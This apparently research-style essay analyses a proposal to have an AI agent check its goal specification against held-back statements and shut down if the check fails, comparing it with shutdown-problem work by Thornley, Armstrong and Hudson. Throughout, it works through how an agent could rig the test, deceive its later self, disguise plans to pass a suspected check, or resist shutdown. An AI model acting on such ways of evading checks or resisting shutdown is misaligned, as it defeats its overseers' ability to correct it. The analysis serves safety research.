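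The goal also has to refer to the fact itself and not to a sign of it. Suppose the designers install "*g* if the test returns 'pass', else shutdown" by mistake. As long as nobody tampers with the test, this goal produces the same behaviour as *u*. But the robot can get 1 by forcing a "pass". The same problem arises if the goal refers to what the robot will believe, because the robot could then deceive its later self. With *u*, it would gain nothing from this deception, since a later self that always believed *h* would always pursue *g*, which is worth only 0.7 by the robot's present standard.

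If a developer trained the robot only in places where it couldn't tamper, they couldn't tell these goals apart by watching it. Gillen has in mind an AI that people understand well enough to edit, so they could inspect which goal it has.

An agent with no reason to rig the test may also have little reason to run it. If *p* is the probability of *h*, acting on an accurate test is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. Without the test, the robot gets the larger of *p* and (1 − *p*)*s*, so the test adds the smaller. A robot that is 95% sure of its specification and values shutdown at 0.1 gains only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the time or electricity needed for the test outweighs that gain, the robot skips it and orders from the cafés.

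### Thornley's objection

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on the shutdown problem and comments on LessWrong as EJT, was the reader who had doubted that such an agent could have consistent beliefs. *All of EJT's Comments + Replies* contains his side of the exchange. Gillen replied that the agent knows it could manipulate the test but doesn't want to. Thornley then asked what the conditional goal looks like as a set of preferences over outcomes. He suspected that the answer would involve incomplete preferences.

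His reasoning relies on two standard assumptions. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, in which case any improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers a first option to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third.

A useful agent must prefer some plans to others, given that they pass the check. Suppose a robot prefers A+, a plan for hot coffee, to A, a plan for lukewarm coffee. If it is indifferent between A and shutting down, it must prefer A+ to shutting down, and it might try to raise the probability that A+ passes. If it is indifferent between A+ and shutting down, it must prefer shutting down to A, and it might try to lower the probability that A passes. It can't be indifferent in both cases, so it has a reason to interfere with the check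 on at least one of the plans.

This applies the second of three theorems that Thornley (2024) proved in *The shutdown problem* about agents with an off-button. His example is an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, depending on when somebody presses the button, and it can discover zero to five facts in either case. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent must prefer one life to the other in at least 30.

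The first theorem, which Thorstad sets out, connects such preferences to attempts to prevent or cause a button press. The agent has three choices, including leaving the button alone, and each leads to a different probability of a press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that an agent that prefers one outcome to another also prefers a higher probability of getting the one it prefers. Thornley calls this assumption Better Chances. The third theorem implies that the trouble of interfering won't always deter an agent. An agent patient enough to give up something now for more later will sometimes also make a sacrifice now to prevent or cause a press later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

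John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion by considering only the agent's behaviour in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, which Thornley cited in his comment. Designers want an agent that never spends resources to get the button pressed or keep it unpressed, but does spend resources to get better results whether or not it is pressed. No single complete ranking of outcomes produces both kinds of behaviour.

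### The medical test

Gillen answered by comparing the agent to a patient, who doesn't tamper with a medical test to make it come out negative because the patient needs the result to decide what to do next. Thornley objected that patients want accurate information because it serves their own goals. Accurate information about the check would serve the agent only if its goal were to do what people really want, and nobody can assume that, given how hard it is to give an AI the right goal.

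Gillen replied that he had constructed *u* to make information about *h* useful to the agent even if *g* is a poor specification. He agreed that the agent may prefer *h* to be true, as a patient prefers to be healthy. He also insisted that the description of an outcome must include *h*.

Gillen is right that *u* does not require incomplete preferences. The payoffs in the table above rank every combination of *h* and what the robot does. The gap in the ranking that Thornley suspected appears only when outcomes are described without *h*. "The robot shuts down" is then better than "the robot makes coffee" in some cases and worse in others, so no fixed ranking of the two holds in every case.

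Thornley is right that the agent will care how the check comes out. With *s* at 0.5, the robot prefers that *g* be sound, and Gillen doesn't dispute this. But a preference gives an agent a reason to act only if some action can make the preferred outcome more likely. Thornley's first theorem assumes that such an action exists, because its three actions lead to three different probabilities of a press. If *h* is outside the robot's influence, every action leaves its probability at 0.7, and Better Chances doesn't favor any action over another. Neither of them makes this point in the exchange, but it seems to settle most of the disagreement. Their remaining dispute is about whether designers can put *h* outside the agent's influence.

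The theorems do apply to Gillen's agent if a person also has an ordinary off-button. Once the check passes, making coffee is worth 1 to the robot and shutting down is worth 0. The robot can influence whether somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent that.

Thornley's last objection seems too strong as stated. The accurate test is worth 0.15 to the robot because of *u* alone, and the calculation doesn't assume that the robot cares what people want. His worry has more force if the designers fail to install *u* properly. An airline pilot who would lose her licence over poor eyesight has a reason to memorise the eye chart, because she wants to fly whether or not she can see well. Someone deciding whether to buy glasses has no such reason. Gillen's agent is meant to be like the person deciding about glasses, but if it ends up wanting *g* regardless, and sees a failed check as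 what would stop it, it will try to rig the test as the pilot would.

### An agent with no preference about the result

Thornley had suggested another approach in his first comment. The designers could make the agent lack a preference between any two outcomes that differ in whether its plan passes the check. The agent would then never give anything up to influence the result, even if it could.

Thornley's design requires what he calls a preferential gap. His essay *The Shutdown Problem*, which has the same title as his paper, gives the example of someone who has no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown. Raising the clown's salary by a dollar wouldn't create a preference, as it would if the person were merely indifferent. Thornley wants agents to have such a gap between any two lives of different lengths, but ordinary preferences between lives of the same length.

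He adds a principle for choices that involve chance, which he calls Timestep Dominance. In his example, an agent can leave the button alone or block it:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Total value if early | Chance of late shutdown | Total value if late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

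An agent that maximises expected value blocks the shutdown button only because blocking makes later shutdown more likely. Leaving the button alone is better whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each time of shutdown and ignores how they change the probability of each time, so it leaves the button alone.

He argues that resisting shutdown always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal, so resisting always comes out worse in this comparison. He makes an exception for blocking the button by accident, such as a lemonade-selling agent putting its stand on top of the button because that is the best spot in town.

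The same comparison works for the check if the two columns for *h* in the earlier table replace early and late shutdown. Suppose the robot could make *h* true by giving up 0.01 in value, with a small chance that the attempt fails. Compared with an accurate test with no such loss, this is worse by 0.01 whether *h* turns out true or false. A robot with Thornley's preferences would therefore decline, whereas a robot with *u* would accept, because its expected value would rise from 0.85 to almost 0.99. This is an advantage of Thornley's approach, because designers who chose it wouldn't have to put *h* beyond the robot's influence.

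But the robot may also decline to find out whether its goal is faulty. If running the accurate test lowers the payoff by 0.01, the robot gets 0.99 when *h* is true and 0.49 when *h* is false. If it skips the test and pursues *g*, it gets 1 and 0. Each option does better in one case, so neither dominates, and the designers would have to add another rule to decide between them. One critic of Thornley's proposal expects such cases to be typical and thinks that almost every way of deciding them would be catastrophic. Thornley replies that his principle doesn't have to decide every choice, as long as it rules out resisting shutdown. That reply works for a button that a person presses, but the test does nothing unless the agent runs it. Hudson adds that an agent that ignores its effect on when it will shut down may give great weight to very unlikely cases, and could perform badly or resist correction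 as a result.

Wentworth worries that an agent with gaps in its preferences may behave as though it had filled them. It could cause the shutdown button to be pressed in some cases and prevent this in others, keeping the overall probability the same but getting better results in the cases where it stays on. People would then lose control of the button even though the number of presses hadn't changed. Designers of the check would face the same problem, since the robot that swapped the meanings of "pass" and "fail" also left the chance of a pass at one half. Thornley replied that filling gaps can only add preferences, so it can't reverse the preference for not resisting that dominance already gives the agent.

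Researchers dispute whether gaps in an agent's preferences can last. Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps lead agents to follow plans that are worse by the agents' own standards. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen presents theorems to the contrary. Gillen had argued with Thornley about this before. He thought that any single sequence of actions from an agent with gaps could also have come from an ordinary maximiser with the same world model. Thornley looked at what the agent would do across many possible choices, where the two differ. An agent with gaps may reliably choose A+ over A, yet sometimes choose B and sometimes not when B is offered against either of them. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* defines lacking a preference as choosing randomly in this way, and notes that no single utility function can represent the result. Gillen's *u*, by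 contrast, fits standard expected utility theory without modification.

### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, an older proposal by Stuart Armstrong, gives the agent as much utility for shutting down as it expects to get from carrying on. This amount changes with the agent's prospects, so the designers don't have to guess the right fixed value. Thornley points out that the proposal makes the agent's ranking of two options depend on what else is available, which violates an assumption that his first two theorems share.

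Armstrong designed the method for interruptions from outside, but it can be adapted to the check by giving the robot the full value of *g* for shutting down when *h* is false. An accurate test is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, the same as making *h* true. The robot no longer gains by changing the fact, and it still gains 0.3 from the test, because without one it doesn't know which branch to follow. However, if the test loses the robot more value than changing *h* does, the robot would rather change *h*, since this also settles which branch to follow.

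Hudson describes another fault in the method that also applies here. The agent gains by making itself expect great success just before it shuts down, because its payoff for shutting down is based on that expectation. If the coffee robot foresees a failed check, it could convince itself that its coffee was certain to arrive and so get a higher payoff for switching itself off. Hudson adds that the method doesn't address new agents the first one builds, which might resist correction.

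Gillen called this family of solutions unnatural and said it creates other problems. His own agent doesn't need to be neutral, and shuts down even if it would rather live in a world where it didn't have to. This is an advantage as long as *h* is fixed. But if the agent can influence *h*, its preference for one kind of world gives it a reason to interfere with it.

### Hudson's transformation

Hudson's method scores actions as though the agent would refuse any update, then adds a bonus for accepting. The method avoids the incentive for self-deception because the agent cares only about its score for the present action, which it can receive after choosing the action but before carrying it out. Any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs or goal then comes too late to affect the score.

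Hudson also extends the method to agents that the first one builds. An update to any of them takes effect only if that agent and all its predecessors accept it, and a penalty discourages building agents that don't follow the scheme. Both measures require the designers to define what counts as building an agent, which Hudson leaves to further research.

Two small experiments tested the basic method. In the first, an agent crossed a grid towards a target and could disable two tiles that might order it to shut down. One tile's orders were legitimate and the other's weren't, and the agent was supposed to disable only the second. The agent with the transformed goal usually disabled only that tile. A standard agent, agents with an extra reward for accepting updates, and an agent with hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In the second experiment, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit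 under supervision led to an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for being updated also worked well. An agent with that reward sometimes ignored the ripe fruit beside it and sought out supervised fruit to get the update.

Designers could apply Hudson's method to a self-run check, though Hudson doesn't, by treating a failed check as an update that replaces *g* with shutdown. The robot would then score each action by how well it would serve *g* if no such update ever took effect. It would have no reason to use resources on either tampering with the check or running it, so someone else would have to make sure the check took place.

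The designs therefore differ in whether the robot would give up 0.01 to make *h* true when it already has a free, accurate test, and whether it would give up 0.01 to get an accurate test when it has none.

| Design | Pays to make *h* true | Pays for an accurate test |
|---|---|---|
| Gillen's *u*, with *s* = 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Thornley's incomplete preferences | no | undecided |
| Utility indifference, adapted to the check | no | yes |
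| Hudson's transformation of *g* | no | no |

Utility indifference makes the robot respond to both offers as desired, but only if the robot can't manipulate its own expectations. Gillen's design gives the robot a strong reason to look for faults, but requires making *h* impossible to influence.

### A fact about the agent's own reasoning

*h* is a fact about what the optimiser would return, and the agent plans with that same optimiser. Freezing a copy of the optimiser stops the agent from editing it, but under some decision theories the agent may still have some control over the copy's output. Neither Gillen nor his commenters discuss this further difficulty.

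Two copies of a program are in separate rooms, and each must choose left or right. A copy gains 1 if it goes right and 10 if the *other* copy goes left. Neither choice affects the other, so causal decision theory recommends going right, and each copy ends up with 1. But the copies run the same program on the same inputs, so they always make the same choice, and if both go left, each gets 10. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, recommends going left, because an agent following it chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs.

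Gillen's comparison of *h* to a logical fact gives less protection against this kind of reasoning. The robot's decisions don't affect whether 7,919 is prime. The output of the robot's own optimiser is also a logical fact, but a robot that reasons this way may believe that its decisions partly determine that output.

Suppose the robot is choosing the plan it will follow if the check passes, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the tested planner would return the same plan. Assume for simplicity that the check fails whenever the two plans differ, and that shutdown is again worth 0.5. The plain café plan always fails the check, so it is worth 0.5. The kettle plan passes whenever the planners agree and succeeds nine times in ten, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The robot could also rework the café plan to fit the list, ordering from the street with a stranger's money. The reworked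 plan has a 95% chance of passing if the planners agree, so its overall chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. It has a 99% chance of getting the coffee, so it is worth 0.855 × 0.99 + 0.145 × 0.5 ≈ 0.92.

The robot prefers the reworked plan because choosing it seems to make a pass more likely. An evidential reasoner would do the same, since the choice is favorable evidence about *h*. A causal reasoner treats the probability of *h* as the same whichever plan it chooses, so it gains nothing by reworking the café plan.

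The 90% figure is the weak point in this argument. The tested planner pursues *g* alone and has no information about the check, so it has no reason to place its orders from the street. It would return the plain café plan, the check would fail, and the robot would shut down no matter how carefully it had chosen its own plan. A robot that understood its design would therefore expect much less agreement between the planners.

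The argument is stronger if the tested planner suspects that it is part of a check, because both planners would then have a reason to choose the reworked plan, and each could expect the other to choose it. Gillen already needs to keep the tested planner from having any information about the check, and this is another reason to do so. The two planners might also agree when several plans serve *g* equally well, because they use the same search and so may break ties the same way.

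Designers could build the agent to reason causally, but it might replace its decision theory if it expected another one to serve *u* better. Gillen argues that the agent would keep *u* if it could rewrite itself, but this argument covers only its goal. Designers could instead run the test with an unrelated optimiser, but the result would show what a different planner does with *g*.

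## What a single test can and cannot show

Passing the test is evidence about *g* only if the planner wasn't trying to pass when it made its plan. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen therefore wants the inner call, O(WM, *g*), to run as if there were no test. During this call, the world model should describe the robot's situation when it began planning for *u* and predict that the robot will carry out the new plan immediately.

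### Hiding the check from the planner

Gillen thinks this is feasible because agents simulate other agents all the time. A chess program has to predict its opponent's replies, as people do in any adversarial game, and the simulated opponent never realizes it is simulated. He allows that this may be harder to build into more powerful agents, but doesn't expect it to be a major hurdle.

Chess is an easy case, though, because the program's imagined opponent sees only a board, and no position reveals whether the game is real. The coffee robot's inner planner uses a world model detailed enough to predict what deliveries cost and when neighbours complain. That model also contains *h* and the rule that connects *h* to the test, because the planner for *u* needs both. The designers therefore need to give the inner call an edited copy of the model, although Gillen's notation suggests that both calls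 use the same one.

Deleting *h* from the copy may not be enough, because a good planner could infer the check from the model's other predictions. The model might still predict that the designers keep a file of nine statements about coffee, or that robots of this make sometimes switch themselves off before boiling any water. The designers could delete these predictions too, but each deletion makes the model a little less accurate. After enough deletions, the plan they test is no longer the one a well-informed optimiser would make.

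Even a slight suspicion can change the plan. Suppose ordering from twelve cafés gets the coffee with probability 0.99 but always fails a check. In the reworked version, the drivers wait round the corner and the robot carries the cup home. This succeeds with probability 0.98, because the robot might spill it, and would pass a check 95% of the time. If the planner gives the existence of a check a probability of *c*, the two plans are worth

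- **plain café plan:** 0.99 × (1 − *c*)
- **reworked café plan:** 0.98 × (1 − *c*) + 0.98 × 0.95 × *c*

The reworked plan is worth more once *c* exceeds about 1.1%. The numbers are invented, but the threshold is low because disguising a plan often gives up little of its value, while a planner that is caught loses everything. A later section reports measurements of how often language models recognise a test.

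A reader of Gillen's post suggested editing the world instead of the planner's beliefs. The AI would plan for a model world, identical to the real one except that the copy of the AI inside it never checks its plans. It would look for an output that achieves the goal in that world, then predict whether that output would break any held-back statement there. If so, the AI would shut down; otherwise, it would produce the output in the real world.

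The reader also found a way this could fail. A plan might have the AI edit its own source code by moving to a certain place, deleting some characters and typing others. The edit works as intended in the model world, but the real code also includes the check, so the same keystrokes could delete part of the check and leave a program that no longer runs.

The reader also worried at first that the AI in the model world would read its own code to find out which world it was in. The reader withdrew this objection after noticing that the scheme searches for the output that would achieve the goal, rather than predicting what that AI would do. Such a search doesn't require finding out which world the AI is in. By the same reasoning, Gillen's inner planner is safer as a plain search through plans than as a simulated agent with a situation to investigate, even though he defends the idea by pointing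 to simulated agents.

Gillen replied that he wasn't sure how this differed from his own solution. One difference is that the reader's AI carries out the plan it tested, while Gillen's tests a plan made for *g* and carries out one made for *u*. The model world's history is also odd, and the reader admitted to finding it confusing. Its designers wrote nine statements for a check and then left the check out of the code. A model that predicts people well might predict that they would notice the omission and intervene.

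### How much a pass is worth

Even if the inner planner has no information about the check, a faulty specification can pass because its plan happens to satisfy *q*, and a correct one can fail, as when the statement about the kettle rules out the forgotten flask. How much evidence a pass provides depends on how often each error occurs.

Nobody has measured either rate, so the following inputs are only illustrative. Before the test, *g* is as likely to be correct as not. A correct *g* passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 20%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that *g* is correct after a pass is

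(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

If a faulty *g* passes 60% of the time, the result is only 0.61, not much better than the 0.5 the designers started with.

| Chance that a faulty *g* passes | Probability that *g* is correct after a pass | Probability that *g* is faulty after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 94% |
| 60% | 61% | 89% |

In both rows, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass because a correct specification rarely fails. A check that misses most faults is therefore still useful when it reports a failure, but a pass is weak evidence that the specification is correct.

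In Gillen's algorithm, the agent goes on to pursue *g* whenever the test comes out true, whether that makes the specification 83% or 61% likely to be correct. Either probability may be too low for the people in the house. Suppose the user values coffee at 1, no coffee at 0, and a robot acting on a faulty specification at −10. At 83%, letting the robot continue is worth about 0.83 − 0.17 × 10 ≈ −0.9 to her, so she would rather it stopped. She needs to be at least 91% sure the specification is correct before she would let the robot continue, and a pass makes her that sure only if fewer than one in ten faulty specifications pass the test.

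### Blind spots that both lists share

One assumption is enough to raise the share of faulty specifications that pass from 20% to 60%. Suppose half of all faulty specifications lead to a kind of harm that never occurred to the designers. *q* doesn't cover it, so these specifications always pass. The other half lead to harms that *q* covers fairly well, and pass 20% of the time. Overall, faulty specifications pass 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the time. A longer list would catch more of the second half but none of the first.

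Such blind spots are likely because the same people write *g* and *q*. The plan and the check also use the same world model, so any gap in it affects both.

Engineers have used similar double arrangements for decades. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same requirements, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. With only two programs, a disagreement can trigger a safe fallback instead. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a railway system near Gothenburg, Sweden, that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. This is close to "*g* if *h*, else shutdown", and it works unless both programs are wrong in the same way.

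To find out how often that happens, Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers explained the need for independence and told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for every program, so that a common set wouldn't filter out mistakes the programs shared.

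Of the programs that passed, six never failed on a million further tests, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But the programs that did fail tended to fail on the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, which is about a hundred standard deviations higher and far too many to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

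About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the reference point at the end or in the middle. A shared classroom doesn't explain the common faults, since in a preliminary analysis all of them involved programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

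Knight and Leveson also suggest that shared mistakes may be more likely to go undetected. A compiler or a few tests will often catch a slip that only one person makes, while a common misconception gets through. If so, testing *g* and *q* carefully before use would remove the careless errors, and a higher proportion of the remaining errors would be blind spots.

The experiment tested versions of one fairly small program, and the paper does not generalise to others. The results also give some reason to keep checking. The paper counts about 16,500 inputs that made at least one version fail, and 92% of these made only one fail. Comparison with almost any other version would have revealed the mistake, although a single poor version caused more than half of all the failures.

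If the designers asked several AI systems to write *q*, the versions might still share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding tools in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. More than half of these made no mistakes in a million further tests. As in 1986, the others failed together more often than they would have by chance, on 429 inputs when 115 were expected if their failures were independent.

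Programs written by models from different companies, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points but instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But some groups still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their programs had made the same mistake.

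Asking a group of AI systems could therefore be worthwhile, but the designers shouldn't treat each additional system's opinion as independent. They also can't easily find out how independent the opinions are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. The designers of *q* face a similar difficulty. They could write deliberately faulty specifications and count how many pass, but these would contain only the faults they had thought of.

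### A second group that looks for mistakes

If an agent makes and checks its plan with the same world model, the check won't catch a mistake in that model. The Space Shuttle's four main computers had the same weakness. They voted on their results, and the others overruled any computer whose result differed. But all four ran the same algorithm, so the vote could catch a broken computer but not a mistake in the program.

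NASA used people to find mistakes in the Space Shuttle's software, which had more than 250,000 lines of code. Richard Feynman described the process in an appendix to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Byrnes cited this account in his discussion with Gillen. The developers checked each new line, then larger and larger sections, and finally the complete system. An independent verification group then found errors only about six times in all the programming for the Shuttle.

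Feynman stressed that these tests were only supposed to measure whether the software was safe, not make it safe, so a failure was alarming even if the error was easy to fix. On this view, designers whose *g* fails the check should worry mainly about how they came to write it and what else they wrote in the same way.

Six errors is an impressive record, but it covers only the kinds of error the group looked for. In the early 1990s, a National Research Council committee reviewed the Shuttle's software and found that the developers' inspections mostly compared one description of the software with a more detailed one. The developers generally didn't ask whether the requirements themselves were right.

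In May 1992, this gap nearly caused a NASA mission to fail. The crew of the shuttle Endeavour were trying to reach a satellite when the routine that calculated their engine firings failed to find a solution, because it stored the shuttle's position and velocity more precisely than the limits it compared them with. The crew succeeded only after people on the ground sent up a suitable value. The National Research Council traced the problem to erroneous requirements, which the software had followed.

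The outside contractor wasn't fully independent either. It had its own methods and staff, but the Shuttle programme controlled its budget and decided which functions it could examine. NASA had planned to drop the contractor to save $3.2 million a year, out of about $100 million spent on the software, but kept it after the committee objected. A separate group writing *q* would need similar protection. If the designers of *g* decide what the group may examine, it will miss the same problems they do.

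### Testing until something passes

Suppose every specification the designers can come up with is faulty, and each has a 20% chance of passing the test. After each failure, they write a new one. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so there is about an 89% chance that at least one passes. The robot then pursues a faulty goal that has passed the test.

The designers should have taken the earlier failures as a warning, because failures are evidence about the difficulty of the task as well as about each specification. Suppose the task is equally likely to be manageable, with half of their attempts correct, or too hard for them, with none correct. With the same pass rates as before, *g* is correct with probability 0.61 if the first attempt passes, but 0.008 if the tenth passes after nine failures. The probability falls so far because nine failures in a row would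 be very unlikely if the task were manageable.

Gillen's agent would treat these two passes as equal. He wants its belief about *h* to depend only on the test. This protects the agent from misleading evidence but also makes it ignore the nine discarded specifications, so someone outside the agent has to count them.

The problem is worse when the attempts are not independent. In practice, the designers would find out why a plan failed and fix that. When the café plan breaks the statement about money, they add a spending limit to *g*. When the next plan takes the neighbour's cup, they add a rule about the neighbour. Each patch effectively moves a statement from *q* to *g*, and soon the optimiser is already accounting for everything in *q*, as Gillen had warned.

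They could instead relax *q*. Feynman described this happening with the Shuttle's engines in the same appendix to the Rogers Commission's report. Some of the engines' turbine blades cracked in use. Officials limited the blades to 1,375 seconds of running time and called this conservative, because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. But other turbines with at least that much use had cracked blades, and inspectors had found a crack at 1,375 seconds. Others argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

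### Limiting what each failure reveals

Statisticians have studied how to reuse held-back data without making the results unreliable. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, first showed how quickly the ordinary method fails. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. They put half of the records in a training set and held back the rest.

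An imaginary analyst then looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training records and the held-back records, and combined the best 500. Her predictions appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but on fresh records they were right half the time. She had never trained on the held-back records, but she had used them to decide which attributes to keep.

The remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which the analyst uses to query the held-back data without seeing it directly. If the training set and the held-back set give nearly the same answer to a question, the algorithm returns the training set's answer, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the held-back answer with some random noise and subtracts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%. The number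 of safe questions can grow exponentially with the amount of held-back data, as long as few of them reveal a disagreement.

Thresholdout is of little use with nine statements about coffee, because its guarantees concern averages over many random samples. By a standard bound that Dwork and colleagues use, estimating even one average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 samples. The statements in *q* are few and varied, and the designers didn't draw them at random from everything people want.

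A companion method, SparseValidate, is closer to Gillen's check because it returns only yes or no. Its proof counts the different records of answers the analyst could have seen. Suppose a question fixed in advance has at most a probability β of getting a misleading answer, and the analyst could have seen any of ℓ records before choosing her question. The probability that her question gets a misleading answer is then at most ℓβ.

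This suggests telling the designers as little as possible about the check's results. If they hear only "fail" and stop at the first pass, the only record they can have seen before any given attempt is an unbroken run of failures. So ℓ is 1, and each faulty attempt still has only its original 20% chance of passing. If they also hear which of the nine statements failed, a single failure can take 511 forms, and the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

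The argument holds only if *q* is a random draw that the designers haven't seen, so it fails if they wrote *q* themselves. Another group could write a long list of statements, draw some by lot, and report only the result. Ten attempts would still carry the 89% risk, so the group would need to limit the number of attempts in advance.

Silence about a failure conflicts with the practice Feynman admired. NASA could study the origin of each error only because the verification group explained what it had found. The designers need the same explanation to learn from a failure, but once they have it, they can't use the statement that revealed the failure as an independent test again. They could replace it with a new one each time, as long as somebody can think of one.

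### The faults that remain

In December 2025, Gillen published *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, which criticises the hope that repeated testing and repair will make advanced AI safe. The researcher Paul Christiano had argued that an AI only needs to be roughly corrigible at first, because it will then help its designers correct it further. Gillen expects this process to fix every problem that people can detect and then stop before it reaches the main ones.

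He compares it to building a cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builders can quickly find and fix leaks and drag. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and the lake has no such storms. The builders have to estimate how hard the waves could hit, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. If they fix only the problems they find on the lake, the ship will perform perfectly there but may still sink in the ocean.

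For AI, the severe conditions arise once a system has learned from years of research, improved its own design and thought about what it wants. Gillen thinks current training methods make the problem worse. Developers can usually remove a bad behaviour by training on examples of it, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test, which would leave the cause in place and remove the evidence of it.

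The same reasoning applies to his own check. Suppose again that half of the faulty specifications have blind-spot faults and half have faults that *q* usually detects. Blind-spot faults then account for 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83% of the faulty specifications that pass. If the designers then repair everything that *q* can detect, that share rises to 100%. Fewer faulty specifications remain, but running the check again would not find any of them.

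Gillen accepts that fixing each fault improves the odds of success, but he claims that the improvement soon levels off. He considers the iterative path to safe AI almost certain to fail. He bases that conclusion on imagining, in detail, many flaws that could survive testing, and he admits that someone who goes looking for flaws may overestimate the risk.

One reader asked why an AI couldn't report a problem as it started to appear. Gillen agreed that this could happen with gradual changes, but thought most changes would be sudden, just as people usually realise all at once that they don't endorse one of their habits. Someone replied that people often lose a religious faith in stages, with years of growing suspicion. Gillen called this a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time and sometimes succeeds.

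Unlike the ship, the check on *g* can test the agent's plan against a storm that hasn't happened yet, because the agent predicts what the plan would do. But this works only for storms that its world model predicts correctly and for damage that somebody thought to put in *q*.

### After the pass

The test also examines only one plan, made with the information available at one moment. Once the plan passes, *h* is settled and the agent's goal amounts to *g*, so the agent has the same reasons to pursue *g* to excess as an agent that never had a check.

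Suppose it is a public holiday and the cafés are closed. The planner for *g* chooses the kettle, the plan passes the check, and the robot goes to the kitchen, where the kettle blows a fuse. The robot still needs to get hot coffee on the desk, so when it learns that the twelve hotels in town are serving breakfast, it orders from all of them. The check would have rejected this new plan, but the algorithm does not require the robot to run it again.

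In theory, a plan that specified what to do in every situation, including a blown fuse, would avoid the problem, because the test would then cover the hotels too. But real planners can't work out every contingency in advance, and the ones they leave out are likely to be the ones they didn't foresee. Gillen doesn't say when an agent that learns as it goes should repeat the test.

The robot could repeat the test whenever it makes a new plan. Unlike rewriting *g* until it passes, this keeps the specification the same and gives the test another chance to find a fault in it. With the original illustrative rates, and if the results are independent, a second pass raises the probability that *g* is correct from 83% to 96%. But repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A correct specification that passes 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten checks, and one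 failure is enough to shut the robot down. And if half of all faulty specifications have faults that *q* can never detect, no number of passes can raise the probability that *g* is correct above two-thirds.

A stricter rule would let the robot carry out only the plan that passed, as in the reader's model-world version. The robot could then never order from the hotels, and it would have to stop when the fuse blew, even with a pan on the stove.

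## The shutdown branch: its value and its dangers

### The escape valve

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen acknowledges that designers might fail to stop the agent from influencing *h*. To limit the damage, he suggests what he calls an escape valve, which gives the shutdown branch a higher utility than pursuing *g*. An agent that can rig the result then has an incentive to rig it towards immediate shutdown.

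In the earlier payoff table, the robot gets 1 for achieving a sound *g*, *s* for shutting down when *g* is faulty, and 0 for the two mismatched outcomes. If *s* is 2, a robot that controls *h* gets 1 by making *h* true, but 2 by making it false and shutting down. It could make *h* false by adding an impossible statement to *q*, such as "the kitchen has no floor", so that every plan fails.

The valve gives some protection even if the robot can only influence *h* in the wrong direction, making it true but not false. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that *g* is sound. An accurate test with no downside has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, more than the 1 it gets by making *h* true. It would interfere only if testing reduced that value by more than 0.3.

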